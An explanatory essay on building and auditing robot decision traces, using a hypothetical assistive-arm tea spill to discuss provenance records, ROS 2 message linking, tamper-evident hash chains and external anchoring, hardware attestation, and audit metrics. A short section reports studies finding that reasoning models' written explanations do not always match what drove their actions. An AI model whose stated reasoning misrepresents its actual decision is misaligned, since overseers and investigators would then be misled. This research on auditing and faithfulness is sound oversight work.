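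Lin and colleagues then had the model choose the action first and explain it afterwards. On a set of simulated arm tasks, success was 62.0% without text, 67.1% with the text first and 69.2% with the action first. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) likewise argues that written reasoning is useful more for shaping what a policy learns than as an output. Developers therefore have a practical motive to put the explanation last, where it can't have influenced the movement. Lin and colleagues also trained driving models that could work in either order, depending on the prompt. A trace should store the prompt and the order, because a reader can't tell either from the explanation alone.

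### Language models that choose actions

The problem also occurs outside robotics, as the title of Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* suggests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful, even when the prompts weren't designed to mislead them.

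A more recent experiment is fairly encouraging for planners like the one in FEAST. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took the prompt from one decision and inserted reasoning from another that had ended in a different action. With about 90% of that reasoning inserted, the model's preferred action matched the reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs. The figure was 98.5% when both decisions had ended in the same action. The inserted reasoning had a strong influence, but it did not determine the choice in almost a third of the conflicting pairs.

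*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that some researchers object that tests like these measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The objection matters less to an accident investigator, who mainly wants to know whether the gripper would have opened anyway.

### Summaries written from the log

A user or carer is more likely to read a summary than a log. *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language* (2022) found that a language model could turn a record of the robot's actions, written in a planning language, into an accurate summary. In *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023) trained one system to summarize a simulated robot's actions and answer questions about them, using the robot's video.

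Fluent prose tends to include causal claims. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, a system that narrates a robot's experience. One of its summaries describes a robot that had failed to place a cup in the sink by 1:45, "prompting user intervention". A log showing a failed placement and then a user command would support only the order of events. The user might have stepped in for another reason, and the robot might have succeeded on its next try without her. The distinction hardly matters for a cup in a sink, but a statement such as "the gripper opened because the user selected release" could determine who is blamed for a scald.

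*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often such explanations contained invented details. The language model invented far fewer when it was given the path of decisions behind an action. When it was given only a record of states, it sometimes invented more than when it had no record of behaviour at all, apparently because it was more cautious without one. The rate of invention did not correlate significantly with how well the model predicted the agent's actions, so a good prediction does not show that the accompanying explanation is accurate.

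Language models may be particularly weak at identifying links between components, the kind of connection a model has to get right when it summarises a trace. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), language models correctly answered 97.9% of questions about the structure of three robot software systems. Of the 300 wrong answers, 297 concerned whether one component exchanges messages with another. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may do better.

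The alternative is to derive the explanation from the rules the robot executed. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) does this for a robot that runs memory exercises. When a caregiver asks why the robot ended the task instead of repeating the sequence, the software uses saved snapshots of the behaviour tree and the state to search for a change that would have led the robot to repeat it. It answers that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. Anyone can check this answer against the tree, although 0.8 may still be a bad estimate of the user's frustration.

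Love and colleagues note that a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to match the tree. They also cite a study in which users found such explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones built from templates. One compromise is to let software establish the facts and use the language model only to phrase them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) comes close to this, using data from 18 runs of an inspection task. An algorithm builds structured narratives from the recorded data, and the language model writes its explanations from those narratives.

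### Keeping the text as testimony

The trace should include all this text, because even unfaithful text can help to locate a fault. In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding a coffee pot when its gripper was empty. An investigator who read that would know to look at the camera image and the finger positions from that moment.

Software could do some of this reading. A separate model, given only the images and the text, agreed with a language-model judge 85.4% of the time about whether DeepThinkVLA's text was correct. A wrong statement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish why the robot acted as it did. When the team used the separate model to steer the text as the policy wrote it, the share of claims about holding an object that were correct rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated runs stayed at about 78% to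 79%.

The text is best treated as testimony, like the user's own account, and compared with the physical evidence. If the robot wrote "The cup is above the table", an investigator can check where the policy placed the table's edge, then use the stored images and joint positions to determine independently whether that placement was wrong. If the robot kept the sentence and discarded the images, the investigator would have nothing to compare it with.

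Each piece of text therefore needs a label that gives the model and version that generated it, the inputs the model had, and whether the text came before or after the movement. The label should also include whether anyone has tested the text's effect on this policy's movements, and on which kind of task. Most readers would assume that a field called "reason" had passed such a test, so "text generated before the movement, effect untested" is a better name, though a clumsy one.

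## Joining the records and protecting them from alteration

An investigator can check a robot's written reason only if she can find the image, the decoder reading and the gripper command that belong with it. These usually come from separate programs, often on separate computers, each with its own records. In the tea-cup robot, one program might decode the EEG on a laptop while another plans on the arm's main computer and a third drives the gripper from a small controller in the wrist. Somebody has to join these logs into a single trace and make any later change to it detectable.

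### What ties one record to another

Joining records by time works only if the clocks agree. Suppose the laptop's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead of the arm's. At GUARDIAN's 100 decisions a second, an investigator who matches the gripper's opening to the decoder's log by time will be 30 readings off, and might match it to a "rotate" that the monitor had halted. Computers can synchronise their clocks over a network, but never perfectly, so the trace should include the estimated difference between the clocks and when it was last measured.

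Shared identifiers are more reliable than timestamps. If the decoder numbers its readings and the goal record contains "from reading 48213", the investigator can match the two even if the clocks disagree. The identifiers have to be unique across the whole robot. Bédard, Lajoie and colleagues (2022), in *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems*, identify each message sender and receiver partly by its memory address. Two programs can use the same address, so the full identifier also includes the number of the running program and the identity of the computer.

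Identifiers can get lost when a message passes from one communication system to another, as might happen between a wheelchair and a robotic arm from different makers. *BA-TRACE* (2026) addresses this problem in vehicle software. The program that translates between the two systems is the only one that handles both versions of a message, so it attaches an identifier that links the records on each side.

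Software versions also matter when joining records. If someone retrains the decoder at noon, a version number stored at start-up will be wrong for every reading that afternoon, so each reading should identify the network that produced it.

Identifiers, clocks and versions can show that a program had one piece of data when it produced another, but not that it used the first to produce the second. A trace needs an explicit "derived from" link to show that.

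### The tea cup in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general model for such links. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities.
- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

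The table puts the tea-cup accident into these terms, with each entity feeding into the activity on the next line.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG window, 14:02:07.3 to 14:02:08.3 | Recording | Signals from 22 electrodes | EEG recorder |
| Posterior, "release" 0.84 | Decoding | The EEG window, the network of 3 March | Decoder |
| Passed command, "release" | Checking | The posterior, the limits for each check | Monitor |
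| Goal, "hand empty" | Goal setting | The passed command, the goal rule | Goal-setting program |
| Plan with one step, "release" | Planning | The goal, the domain file, the stored state | Planner |
| Order to open | Execution | The plan, the joint positions | Controller |
| Cup out of the gripper | Opening the gripper | The order, the cup in the gripper | Gripper |

An investigator reads it from the bottom up. The cup appears as two entities, one in the gripper and one outside it, because an entity's aspects are fixed and being in the gripper is one of them. W3C likewise treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities.

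PROV records use separately from derivation. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from the paint. Similarly, if the goal-setting program reads both the decoded command and a routine the carer entered for putting the cup back at two o'clock, both inputs should be recorded as used, though the goal may derive from only one of them.

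PROV doesn't specify how to establish a derivation, so a "derived from" link is a claim by whoever wrote it. An investigator could check the link with a swap test like the one Li and colleagues ran on brain signals, changing the decoded command but not the routine to see whether the goal changes. PROV can also store the provenance of a provenance record, so a trace could show whether a program wrote a link at the time or an investigator inferred it afterwards.

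The agent column needs the most caution. PROV's delegation link records that one agent acted on behalf of another, who by definition keeps some responsibility for the outcome. A developer might naturally use it to record that the decoder acted on the woman's behalf. The trace would then show her as partly responsible for the spilled tea, which she disputes. It is safer to list her as the person whose EEG the robot recorded and leave out the delegation link.

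### Which message caused which

Many robots connect their programs with ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. A program, or node, publishes messages on a named topic such as "decoded command", and any other node can subscribe to that topic. The usual recording tool is rosbag2, which saves the messages to a file for later playback (*ros2probe*, 2026). The file shows what the nodes sent and when, but not which message led to which.

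Suppose it contains these three:

1. At 14:02:08.30, the decoder publishes "release".
2. At 14:02:08.34, the decoder publishes "rotate".
3. At 14:02:08.36, the planner publishes a plan to open the gripper.

The plan comes right after "rotate", but the planner may still have been working on "release". The plan's content isn't enough to tell which instruction it was for, because in some domains a planner could turn a cup by putting it down and gripping it again.

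Bédard and colleagues recover the missing link between a node's incoming and outgoing messages by recording what happens inside the node. When a message arrives, ROS 2 runs code called a callback to handle it. Their tool records when each callback starts and ends, and when the node publishes anything. If the node published the plan during the callback for "release" and on the same thread (a sequence of instructions that the computer runs in order), the tool links the plan to "release". To follow messages between nodes, it matches sent and received messages by topic and sending time in nanoseconds. Developers don't have to change their messages.

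Automatic linking is not enough when a node stores messages for later. Some nodes keep the latest message from each topic and combine them whenever a timer goes off. Others wait until they have one message from every topic. In a planner that waits for both a decoded command and a camera image, the tool would by default link the plan only to whichever arrived last. If that was the image, the trace would link the release to a picture of the table and omit the woman's command. To prevent this, the developer adds a short annotation that lists the node's inputs and outputs and describes how the node combines them. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) also describes detecting direct links automatically and using annotations for the rest.

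Bédard and colleagues tested the tool on a synthetic version of a self-driving system running on two computers. One laser-scanner message led to three vehicle commands, between 370 and 571 milliseconds later, because nodes along the way reused stored data. A single decoded "release" could likewise lead to several gripper commands, and a trace has to allow for that. Tracing added an average of only 0.16 milliseconds to a chain of messages that took about 260 milliseconds. But the paper reports no error rate for the links, and a missing or wrong annotation can make the result incomplete or false.

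Two of the tool's gaps matter for an assistive arm. ROS 2 nodes share the relative positions of objects and robot parts on a topic called /tf, and the tool can't follow those messages after a node stores them. In the tea-cup case, a wrong table position might be the whole explanation. The tool also doesn't cover services and actions, two other ways nodes communicate, although arms often receive their movement commands as actions. Bédard and colleagues expect support for services and actions to be easy to add.

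A direct link is also weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on timing. If the planner sent a routine status message during the callback for "release", the tool would link that message to "release" too. In PROV's terms, the link shows that the callback used one message and generated another, but not that the second was derived from the first.

A manufacturer can do better because it controls the programs and can have each one record the identifiers of the inputs it used. It can then use message tracing to check those entries. Tracing can also detect messages that get lost on the way, as a tool called CARET does, according to the same survey. If the woman had cancelled the command and the cancellation had never reached the controller, a log of sent messages alone would make the robot appear to have ignored her.

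### The ethical black box format

The 2022 draft standard for an ethical black box is the most detailed attempt so far at a common format for robot recorders. In it, Winfield and colleagues define three types of record:

- A single "meta data" record names the robot, its maker and a person to contact.
- A single "data data" record holds the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and newest.
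- The "robot data" records, which make up the rest, hold sensor readings, motor positions, camera images, commands and decisions.

When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data record and carries on. The draft suggests a sensor record every 2 seconds and a camera image every 10. At that rate, a recorder with room for 400 records, the number in one of the draft's examples, would hold about 11 minutes. A real one could hold much more, but the draft has no rule for freezing the records after an accident. If the carer is busy treating the scald and leaves the arm switched on, a small recorder could erase the accident before anyone thinks of it. (How long the law obliges a maker to keep such records is a separate question.)

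Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not disturb the arm. This one-way rule conflicts with one of the draft's aims, to let a robot answer a user who asks why it just did something. Winfield and colleagues note in a footnote that the robot would have to read its own black box to answer. A separate program that reads a copy of the records and can't control the arm would arguably avoid this conflict.

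The draft's format lacks much of what a trace needs. A robot data record must include the time and a checksum, but nearly everything else is optional, including the field for the robot's decision. That field holds a four-digit code, whose meaning the manufacturer or operator chooses, and a reason, which may be empty. The format has a field for a typed or spoken command, but none for a decoded intent, its confidence or a plan. Manufacturers could put these in the fields reserved for their own use, but each would then do it differently, and investigators would lose most of the benefit of a standard. The records also have no identifiers of their own and cannot refer to one another, so only their order and times connect them.

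The format's origins may explain the gaps. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) shows Winfield's early design for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The design recorded two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and one decision code, such as "turn left". Such a robot doesn't have to estimate a user's intent, and "obstacle on the right" is enough to explain a turn.

An example in the draft shows why time alone is a poor way to join records. The user's command "Halt" has the time 08:40:27.1. The command "Run" appears eight records later with the same time, although the records on either side of it are from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is presumably a copying mistake, but if real records contained it, an investigator who sorted them by time would find the user telling the robot to stop and go at the same instant. One good safeguard in the draft is to store the robot's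 own time as well as the recorder's, so that a reader can see when the two clocks disagree.

The checksum is a short code, computed from the record, that reveals accidental damage. The draft specifies a 64-bit non-cryptographic function but leaves the choice of function open. It also leaves the size unclear, because its tables allow either four characters or eight hexadecimal digits, while 64 bits would need sixteen digits. More importantly, anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match. A stronger function alone wouldn't prevent that, because nothing connects one record's checksum to the next.

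In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete and promised later versions. The project's list of *publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, contains further papers on accident investigation but no second draft.

### A stored world that anyone can rebuild

The tea-cup robot's planner worked from a list of facts, and an investigator needs that list as it was at 14:02:08. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a format for keeping it. A snapshot records the complete state at one moment and has a revision number. It holds entities such as the cup and the table, relations such as "cup above table", and the observations they are based on. Each relation can have a confidence between 0 and 1 and a reference to its evidence, such as "camera observation 5512, 14:02:05".

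Programs change the state only through updates, which add, replace or remove one entity or relation. An update has to name the revision that it starts from. If S(r) is the state at revision r and u is an update, the next state is

S(r + 1) = F(S(r), u)

where F is a fixed rule that gives the same result every time. If u doesn't start from revision r, the software rejects it. It also rejects a relation that involves a missing object, and the removal of an object that a relation still mentions.

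The planner's record then needs only one extra entry, such as "used revision 411". To replay the accident, an investigator takes the first snapshot, applies the updates in order up to revision 411, and gets the facts the planner had. She can then look up observation 5512 to see why the robot placed the cup above the table. The format stores only a reference to the picture, so somebody has to keep the picture itself.

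Rejected updates don't enter the log. Suppose the camera program detects a lap below the cup, but bases its update on revision 410 just after another program has created revision 411. The software would reject the update, and the trace would not show that the camera program had detected the lap. A robot should therefore log rejected updates too.

A learned policy may choose its movements partly at random, so replaying its decision exactly requires restoring its random-number generator as well as replaying the state. Even then, the decision may differ, because rounding errors in a large network's arithmetic can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers.

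Li tested the format on 103 simulated recordings of a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and replay gave exactly the right final state in all of them. This is limited evidence because the test compared only the final state, which a plain text file with no checks also preserved every time. If each update replaced the robot's whole recorded state, as seems likely, one could read the final state from the last line without any replay. An accident investigator needs the states in the middle, but the log kept only 50 frames from each recording, about 7% of the total, or one every 0.3 seconds on average. A gripper can start to open between two of those frames.

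In a second test, Li converted a task from BEHAVIOR-1K, a public collection of household tasks. The task is to move eight food items from a counter into a cabinet. After 16 updates and a replay, all eight were recorded as being in the cabinet. No robot or simulator moved anything, so the test shows that the format can describe the task, but not that it can handle real observations.

Li also damaged the 103 logs in four ways: changing a record, deleting one from the middle, swapping two adjacent records, and duplicating one. The software detected all 412 cases, while a check that each line of the plain file was readable detected none. The protection added only 1.72% to the size of the files, partly because the records were large, at nearly 13 kilobytes each. It adds roughly 220 bytes a record, which would increase the size of the small records in Li's speed test by about half. But even at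 100 records a second, the extra data would total only 80 megabytes an hour.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. Li's program took 24 milliseconds to add 10 records one at a time, 2.1 seconds to add 100, and 51.9 seconds to add 500, while GUARDIAN would produce 500 readings in 5 seconds. The program rechecks the whole log before adding each record, so ten times as many records take about a hundred times as long. At that rate, 10,000 records would take nearly six hours. Keeping track of the last verified record would avoid almost all of this work, and Li proposes something similar. The prototype also allows only one program to write to the log. When the paper came out, the repository was private and lacked the scripts for the main experiments, so others could not yet repeat them.

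### How a hash chain exposes a change

The detections come mainly from a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint, which for SHA-256 is usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

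Giving each record u its own fingerprint, SHA256(u), is not enough, for the same reason that the black box's checksum isn't. Someone who changes the record can replace the fingerprint beside it. The remedy is to include the previous record's fingerprint in the calculation:

h(i) = SHA256(u(i) together with h(i − 1))

Now h(5) depends on record 5 and h(4), which depends on record 4 and h(3), and so on back to the start. A change to record 2 alters every fingerprint from h(2) onwards. The full formula in *Traceable World State* is

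h(i) = SHA256(C(v(i), i, h(i − 1), u(i)))

Here i is the record's position in the log, which makes gaps and swaps easy to identify, and v(i) is the version of the record format. C writes all the fields in one standard form, in alphabetical order and without unnecessary spaces, so that two programs with the same content always compute the same fingerprint.

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each record is a single number. Its fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the record's number, and keeping the last two digits. The first record uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Suppose the manufacturer changes the decoder's 84% to 97% to make the woman's command look unmistakable.

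| Record | Original number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Probability of "release", in % | 84 | 84 | 97 |
| 2. Entropy, in hundredths | 65 | 53 | 44 |
| 3. Gripper opens (1 = yes) | 1 | 72 | 09 |

If the manufacturer changes only the number, record 1 should now have the fingerprint 97, but the log still has 84. If it corrects that as well, record 2 no longer fits, because 7 × 97 + 65 is 744, which gives 44 instead of the stored 53. Correcting record 2 exposes record 3 in the same way. (The toy has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find another number that fits. With SHA-256 that is out of reach.)

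After the manufacturer has corrected record 3 too, the whole log is consistent again. A computer can make these corrections in almost no time. Li's program checked a chain of 500 records in 0.14 seconds, and recomputing the chain would probably take about as long. Only someone who had written down the original last fingerprint, 72, and kept it out of the manufacturer's reach could then detect the forgery.

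Cutting off the end of the log is easier still. If the manufacturer deletes record 3, the first two still fit together, and it can claim that the recorder lost power before the gripper opened. Li acknowledges both weaknesses, but the 412 damaged logs included no example of either. The chain is therefore a good defence against accidental damage and careless editing, but by itself a poor one against the company that owns the recorder.

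### Keeping a fingerprint somewhere else

The recorder can also sign each record digitally with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This stops outsiders from rewriting the log undetected, since they can't produce valid signatures. It doesn't stop anyone who has the secret key, and the manufacturer may well have installed that key in the recorder.

External anchoring deals with that case. The robot regularly sends its latest fingerprint to someone outside the manufacturer's control, for example, once a minute. Nobody can then change the records up to the last anchor without creating a mismatch with the outside copy. Later records can still be rewritten, so an accident should trigger an extra anchor at once. The outside party receives only the fingerprints, so the woman's EEG can stay in her home.

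The idea is not new in robotics. White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019), in *Black Block Recorder*, were worried that a robot's maker might alter or cut short its records after an accident, and built anchoring into rosbag2. Their chain uses a related function, HMAC, which takes a key as well as a text, with the previous fingerprint as the key:

h(i) = HMAC(h(i − 1), message i)

The chain starts from a random number, so two recordings with the same beginning don't produce the same fingerprints. Each topic has its own chain, whose start depends on the start of the previous chain. Separate chains would suit a robot with many programs better than a single log would.

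The recorder sends selected fingerprints to a blockchain, a shared ledger that several parties keep copies of. Both the robot and the recorder have to sign each submission, so someone who steals one key can't add a false entry. Either the recorder or the owner can permanently close a log. One small wheeled robot with 20 topics writes 1.4 megabytes of records a second. White and colleagues estimate that sending one fingerprint per topic per second from this robot would take about 110 kilobits a second. Fingerprints make up less than 6 kilobits of that, and most of the rest is signatures and packaging.

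A home robot could probably use a much simpler system. White and colleagues concede that trust in a ledger can falter if one party dominates the computers that maintain it, and a manufacturer's own blockchain would be little better than its own server. The tea-cup robot might only need to send one signed fingerprint a minute to the woman's phone and to her care provider. The manufacturer is unlikely to control both, and neither the woman nor her care provider has an obvious reason to help it. But a ledger or a phone can reliably establish only the order of events, so the exact time of the accident still depends on the robot's clocks.

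Anchoring can also work when the recorder overwrites old records. In a chain like Li's, each record contains its predecessor's fingerprint, so an auditor can still check the surviving records against a later anchor. The anchor should include the latest record's number, and the auditor needs to know how many old records the recorder was allowed to delete.

### Which software wrote the record?

A signed and anchored log still doesn't prove which software was running. Suppose the manufacturer states that the woman's arm used the decoder from 3 March, and the log lists the same decoder. The software in question wrote the log, so the log isn't independent evidence. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes about itself, and proposes supporting it with evidence from a chip.

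Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can keep a running fingerprint of the software as it loads. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. An independent verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, using a key it holds. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with the value for the approved software. Because the random number changes each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. Sokolov also adds the fingerprint of the robot's or program's latest action to the signed data, so the signature ties that action to that software.

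Sokolov tried four cases. The approved software with a fresh random number passed. A changed model fingerprint failed the comparison, an old answer to a new request counted as expired, and a forged action didn't match the signature. The chip was a software imitation, the action record was made up, and the model's fingerprint was a placeholder, so the results show that the steps work together but not that a real robot would be secure.

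Retraining complicates this for a brain-controlled arm. Each time someone adjusts the decoder to the woman, its fingerprint changes, and the verifier needs a new approved value that applies only to her robot. If the manufacturer supplies that value, the verifier again has to trust the manufacturer. An independent clinic could instead approve the value after testing the new decoder with her, and could record the decoder's calibration at the same time. Even then, as Sokolov points out, the investigator has to trust the chip's maker and the verifier.

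### Genuine records can be false or incomplete

Suppose the woman's robot has all of these protections, but its camera again misplaces the edge of the table. The software stores the relation "cup above table" with a reference to the image. The recorder adds the entry to the chain, signs it and sends the fingerprint to her phone, and the chip confirms that the approved software was running. Every check succeeds, even though the cup is above her lap. The protections establish that the software stored this false relation at 14:02:08, which is useful to know, but they add no evidence about where the table was.

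A program could also be designed to falsify the original record, writing 0.97 when the decoder's output was 0.84. The chain would protect the false number just as well as the true one. Attestation helps here only if someone has examined the approved software and found that it records the decoder's actual output.

Completeness is harder to establish, because a hash chain covers only the entries that reach the recorder. The exoskeleton's log lacked the muscle signals, yet a hash chain over it would have passed every test and shown no gap in the numbering. Programs can partly remedy this by each sending the recorder a short entry every second, even when they have nothing to report, so that a failed sensor or a broken connection shows up as missing entries. That would probably have revealed the missing muscle signals before the accident.

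A program can report regularly and still leave out certain events, so an investigator needs a count from a separate source to detect the omissions. If the gripper's own controller counted seven openings in a day and the trace contains six, one is missing from the trace, although the count can't show what led to that opening.

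## Testing whether an investigator can reconstruct an action

An investigator can infer the wrong cause from a trace even when it is complete and unaltered. For example, the tea-cup robot might have stored "cup above table, from camera observation 5512" just before its gripper opened over the woman's lap. A test could check presence (whether that entry is in the trace), truth (whether the entry is true), or diagnosis (whether a reader can work out from the trace why the tea spilled).

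Software can check whether records are present by reading the log. Checking whether they are true requires an independent measurement, such as one from a second camera that the robot doesn't use. Testing whether people can diagnose an accident from the log requires human participants and an accident whose cause the testers already know. Kim and Parker Jones report none of these tests for GUARDIAN's traces. The most precise published scores for a robot's audit records come from a framework called TRACE and measure whether records are present.

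### Four layers and three scores

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes that a robot should document each decision as it makes it, instead of leaving someone to explain it later. TRACE divides the robot's decision-making into four layers:

- Semantic Perception turns sensor data into objects. Each object has an identifier, a position, a probability for each type of thing it might be, and a list of the evidence: which sensor, which region of its view, and how much weight it carried.
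- Belief Reasoning estimates things that no sensor measures directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked, and links each estimate to the objects it came from.
- Action Synthesis chooses an action. It stores the alternatives, the reason for the choice, and the conditions under which the robot would have chosen differently.
- Execution Verification compares what the robot did with what it meant to do.

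The last layer writes an audit record for every decision. Each record contains the time, the objects, the beliefs, the chosen action, its alternatives, the reason for the choice, the deviation from the intended behaviour, and any warning flags.

In Temel's example, a warehouse robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away and it estimates the collision risk at 0.70. According to the record, the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2.0 metres away, and would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. An investigator could test whether these claims are true by rerunning the decision under those conditions, for example with the worker at 2.0 metres, but Temel reports no such test.

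The warehouse robot has no user signals to interpret, so TRACE has no layer for those signals or the intent decoded from them. A trace for an assistive robot would need to record both.

Temel scores the records in three ways. Evidence traceability is calculated for each decision and then averaged:

evidence traceability = factors with a documented chain to a sensor reading ÷ all factors in the decision

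A second version gives partial credit. If a chain should have three levels and only the sensor reading is missing, that factor counts as two thirds. Temporal continuity measures gaps in the log:

temporal continuity = 1 − (total length of the gaps ÷ length of the period)

Decision reconstructability is meant to measure whether an independent engineer could find out what the robot did, what else it considered, and why it preferred its choice:

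decision reconstructability = [action in log] × [alternatives in log] × [reason in log]

Each bracket is 1 if the item is in the log and 0 if it isn't, so one missing item brings the score for that decision to 0. Scoring involves no engineer, and a false reason in the log counts as much as a true one.

### Where the 98% comes from

Temel simulated a robot making ten decisions a second in a 50-by-30-metre warehouse. The simulation covered five scenarios, including a clear path, a pedestrian crossing and an approaching forklift, with 100 decisions in each. Over the 500 decisions, TRACE scored 98.6% for traceability, 99.0% for continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability.

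The missing percentages largely reflect faults that Temel programmed into the simulation. The program corrupted 3% of evidence links, lost 2% of the links between beliefs, cut short 2% of the reasons, and left out the "would have chosen differently" conditions in 2.5% of decisions. The formula for reconstructability counts only the cut-off reasons, so the expected score is about 98.0%. The paper's text also counts the missing conditions, which would lower the expected score to 95.6%. Under either definition, the score roughly reflects how often Temel chose to break the records and doesn't measure how often a real robot would break them.

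The reported figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 23 incomplete records out of 500, which is a score of 95.4%, not 98.1%. The clear-path scenario's score of 96.6% is impossible for 100 decisions that each score 0 or 1, so Temel may have given partial credit that the formula doesn't allow. Continuity is reported as 99.0% overall, but the scores for the five scenarios (100% in four and 99% in the fifth) average 99.8%. The text attributes the loss in traceability to 7 of the 500 decisions. Those seven could lower the average to 98.6% only if nothing in them was traceable, and the standard deviation would then be about 12 points, not the reported 7.

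The comparison with other methods is a bigger problem than those slips. The results table includes LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input affected one output of a network. LIME scores 25–30% for traceability and 0% for continuity. Temel didn't run these methods for the comparison but estimated their scores from what they are designed to do, and neither is designed to keep records. The table doesn't include the most natural comparison, an ordinary timestamped log of the same robot.

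The tea-cup robot could score 100% on all three measures even if its log left out the decoded command. The log would still contain the release, the alternatives "hold" and "rotate", and the reason "cup above table" with a link to the camera image. Temel computes the scores only from what is in the log, so omitting a factor that influenced the decision doesn't lower them.

Continuity has a similar weakness. A score of 99% over a day allows 14 minutes of missing records, and the formula gives a gap at three in the morning the same weight as a gap at the moment the gripper opened. The exoskeleton's recorder could have scored 100% despite losing the muscle signals, because it kept writing its other values every second.

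Temel acknowledges that the scores don't show whether investigators would find the records useful, and plans studies with incident investigators. The scores could still be an easy daily check that the recorder is working.

### What remains after a day

Temel estimates 2–5 kilobytes of records per decision. At ten decisions a second, that is 1.7–4.2 gigabytes a day for each robot, or more than 30 petabytes for 100,000 robots over six months. The estimate covers only the documented reasoning, since a few kilobytes couldn't also hold the camera images.

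TRACE would keep all records for 24 hours. After that, to save space, it would keep full records only for flagged decisions and summarize the rest, with compressed archives for long-term storage. The summaries would preserve part of the chain of reasons, but an investigator might not find the alternatives considered or the link to the original sensor reading.

The flags come from the layer that compares the robot's actual actions with its intended actions. In the tea-cup accident, the gripper opened as the controller commanded, so the software might flag nothing. If the woman spends two days in hospital before anyone asks for the data, the full record could be gone. A carer should therefore be able to flag a period by hand, and the robot should probably flag every release that doesn't end with the object on a known surface.

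A home robot may not need this saving, because six months of records for one robot would take about 300 to 760 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. The petabytes are a problem for a company that wants to keep a whole fleet's records in one place.

### Staged accidents with real investigators

The RoboTIPS project, which developed the ethical black box, has come closest to testing diagnosis. It staged accidents and asked people who didn't know the script to explain them. In the plan proposed by Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, a neighbour and a paramedic with no robotics background would come upon the scene without knowing what had happened. Investigators from outside the project would then have one day with the recorder data and the witnesses' written accounts.

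The pandemic delayed the plan, so the project first tried the witnesses' part online. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, asked participants to imagine finding Rose, the elderly woman in the project's fictional care-robot case, on her floor. Her robot was moving back and forth nearby, and her legs had bruises that the robot might have caused. The participants decided what they would do and then gave their observations and guesses. Such witnesses see only the aftermath, so their beliefs about the robot's part in the fall are partly speculation.

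Winfield's blog describes the first staged version, which used a Pepper robot in a studio flat in April 2022. All five volunteers were men, so Rose became Ross. A neighbour found him injured in the kitchen beside an overturned chair. The robot was wandering about and had raised no alarm. The others played a paramedic, a cleaner and the house manager, and only Ross knew the whole scenario. Two colleagues from Oxford inspected the robot and the room, read the recorder data and interviewed everyone. Winfield reports that the witnesses were sometimes unreliable, but that the investigators worked out the robot's role correctly by comparing the witnesses' accounts with the data. He withheld the detailed findings because the team planned to stage the same accident again.

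RoboTIPS (2025) lists that second run and a case in which a girl's attachment to a toy robot dog caused her stress, partly because a virus had changed the dog's behaviour. In the toy case, the team staged only the investigation, because acting out the harm to a child would have been unethical. The exoskeleton exercise followed in 2024.

| Date | Robot | Investigators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
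| April 2022 (pilot) | Pepper care robot | Two Oxford colleagues | Correct about the robot's role |
| July 2022 | Pepper care robot | One expert in accident investigation, one in robot safety | Correct about the robot's role |
| June 2023 | Toy dog | Volunteers, using testimony and recorder data | Found the cause of the misbehaviour |
| February 2024 | Exoskeleton | Two volunteers | Found the power loss; unsure about the scuffle |

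These are good results, but it is hard to know how much the recorder contributed to them, because no second team investigated the same accident without its data. The project team had disconnected the exoskeleton's power on purpose, so the investigators' answer about the worker's fall was certainly right. The script doesn't settle whether he had pushed his supervisor earlier, so nobody could check an answer to that question. The investigators were also not entirely outsiders. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, received no briefing on the scenario, but he had co-written the 2020 proposal that the investigation team should include no project researchers.

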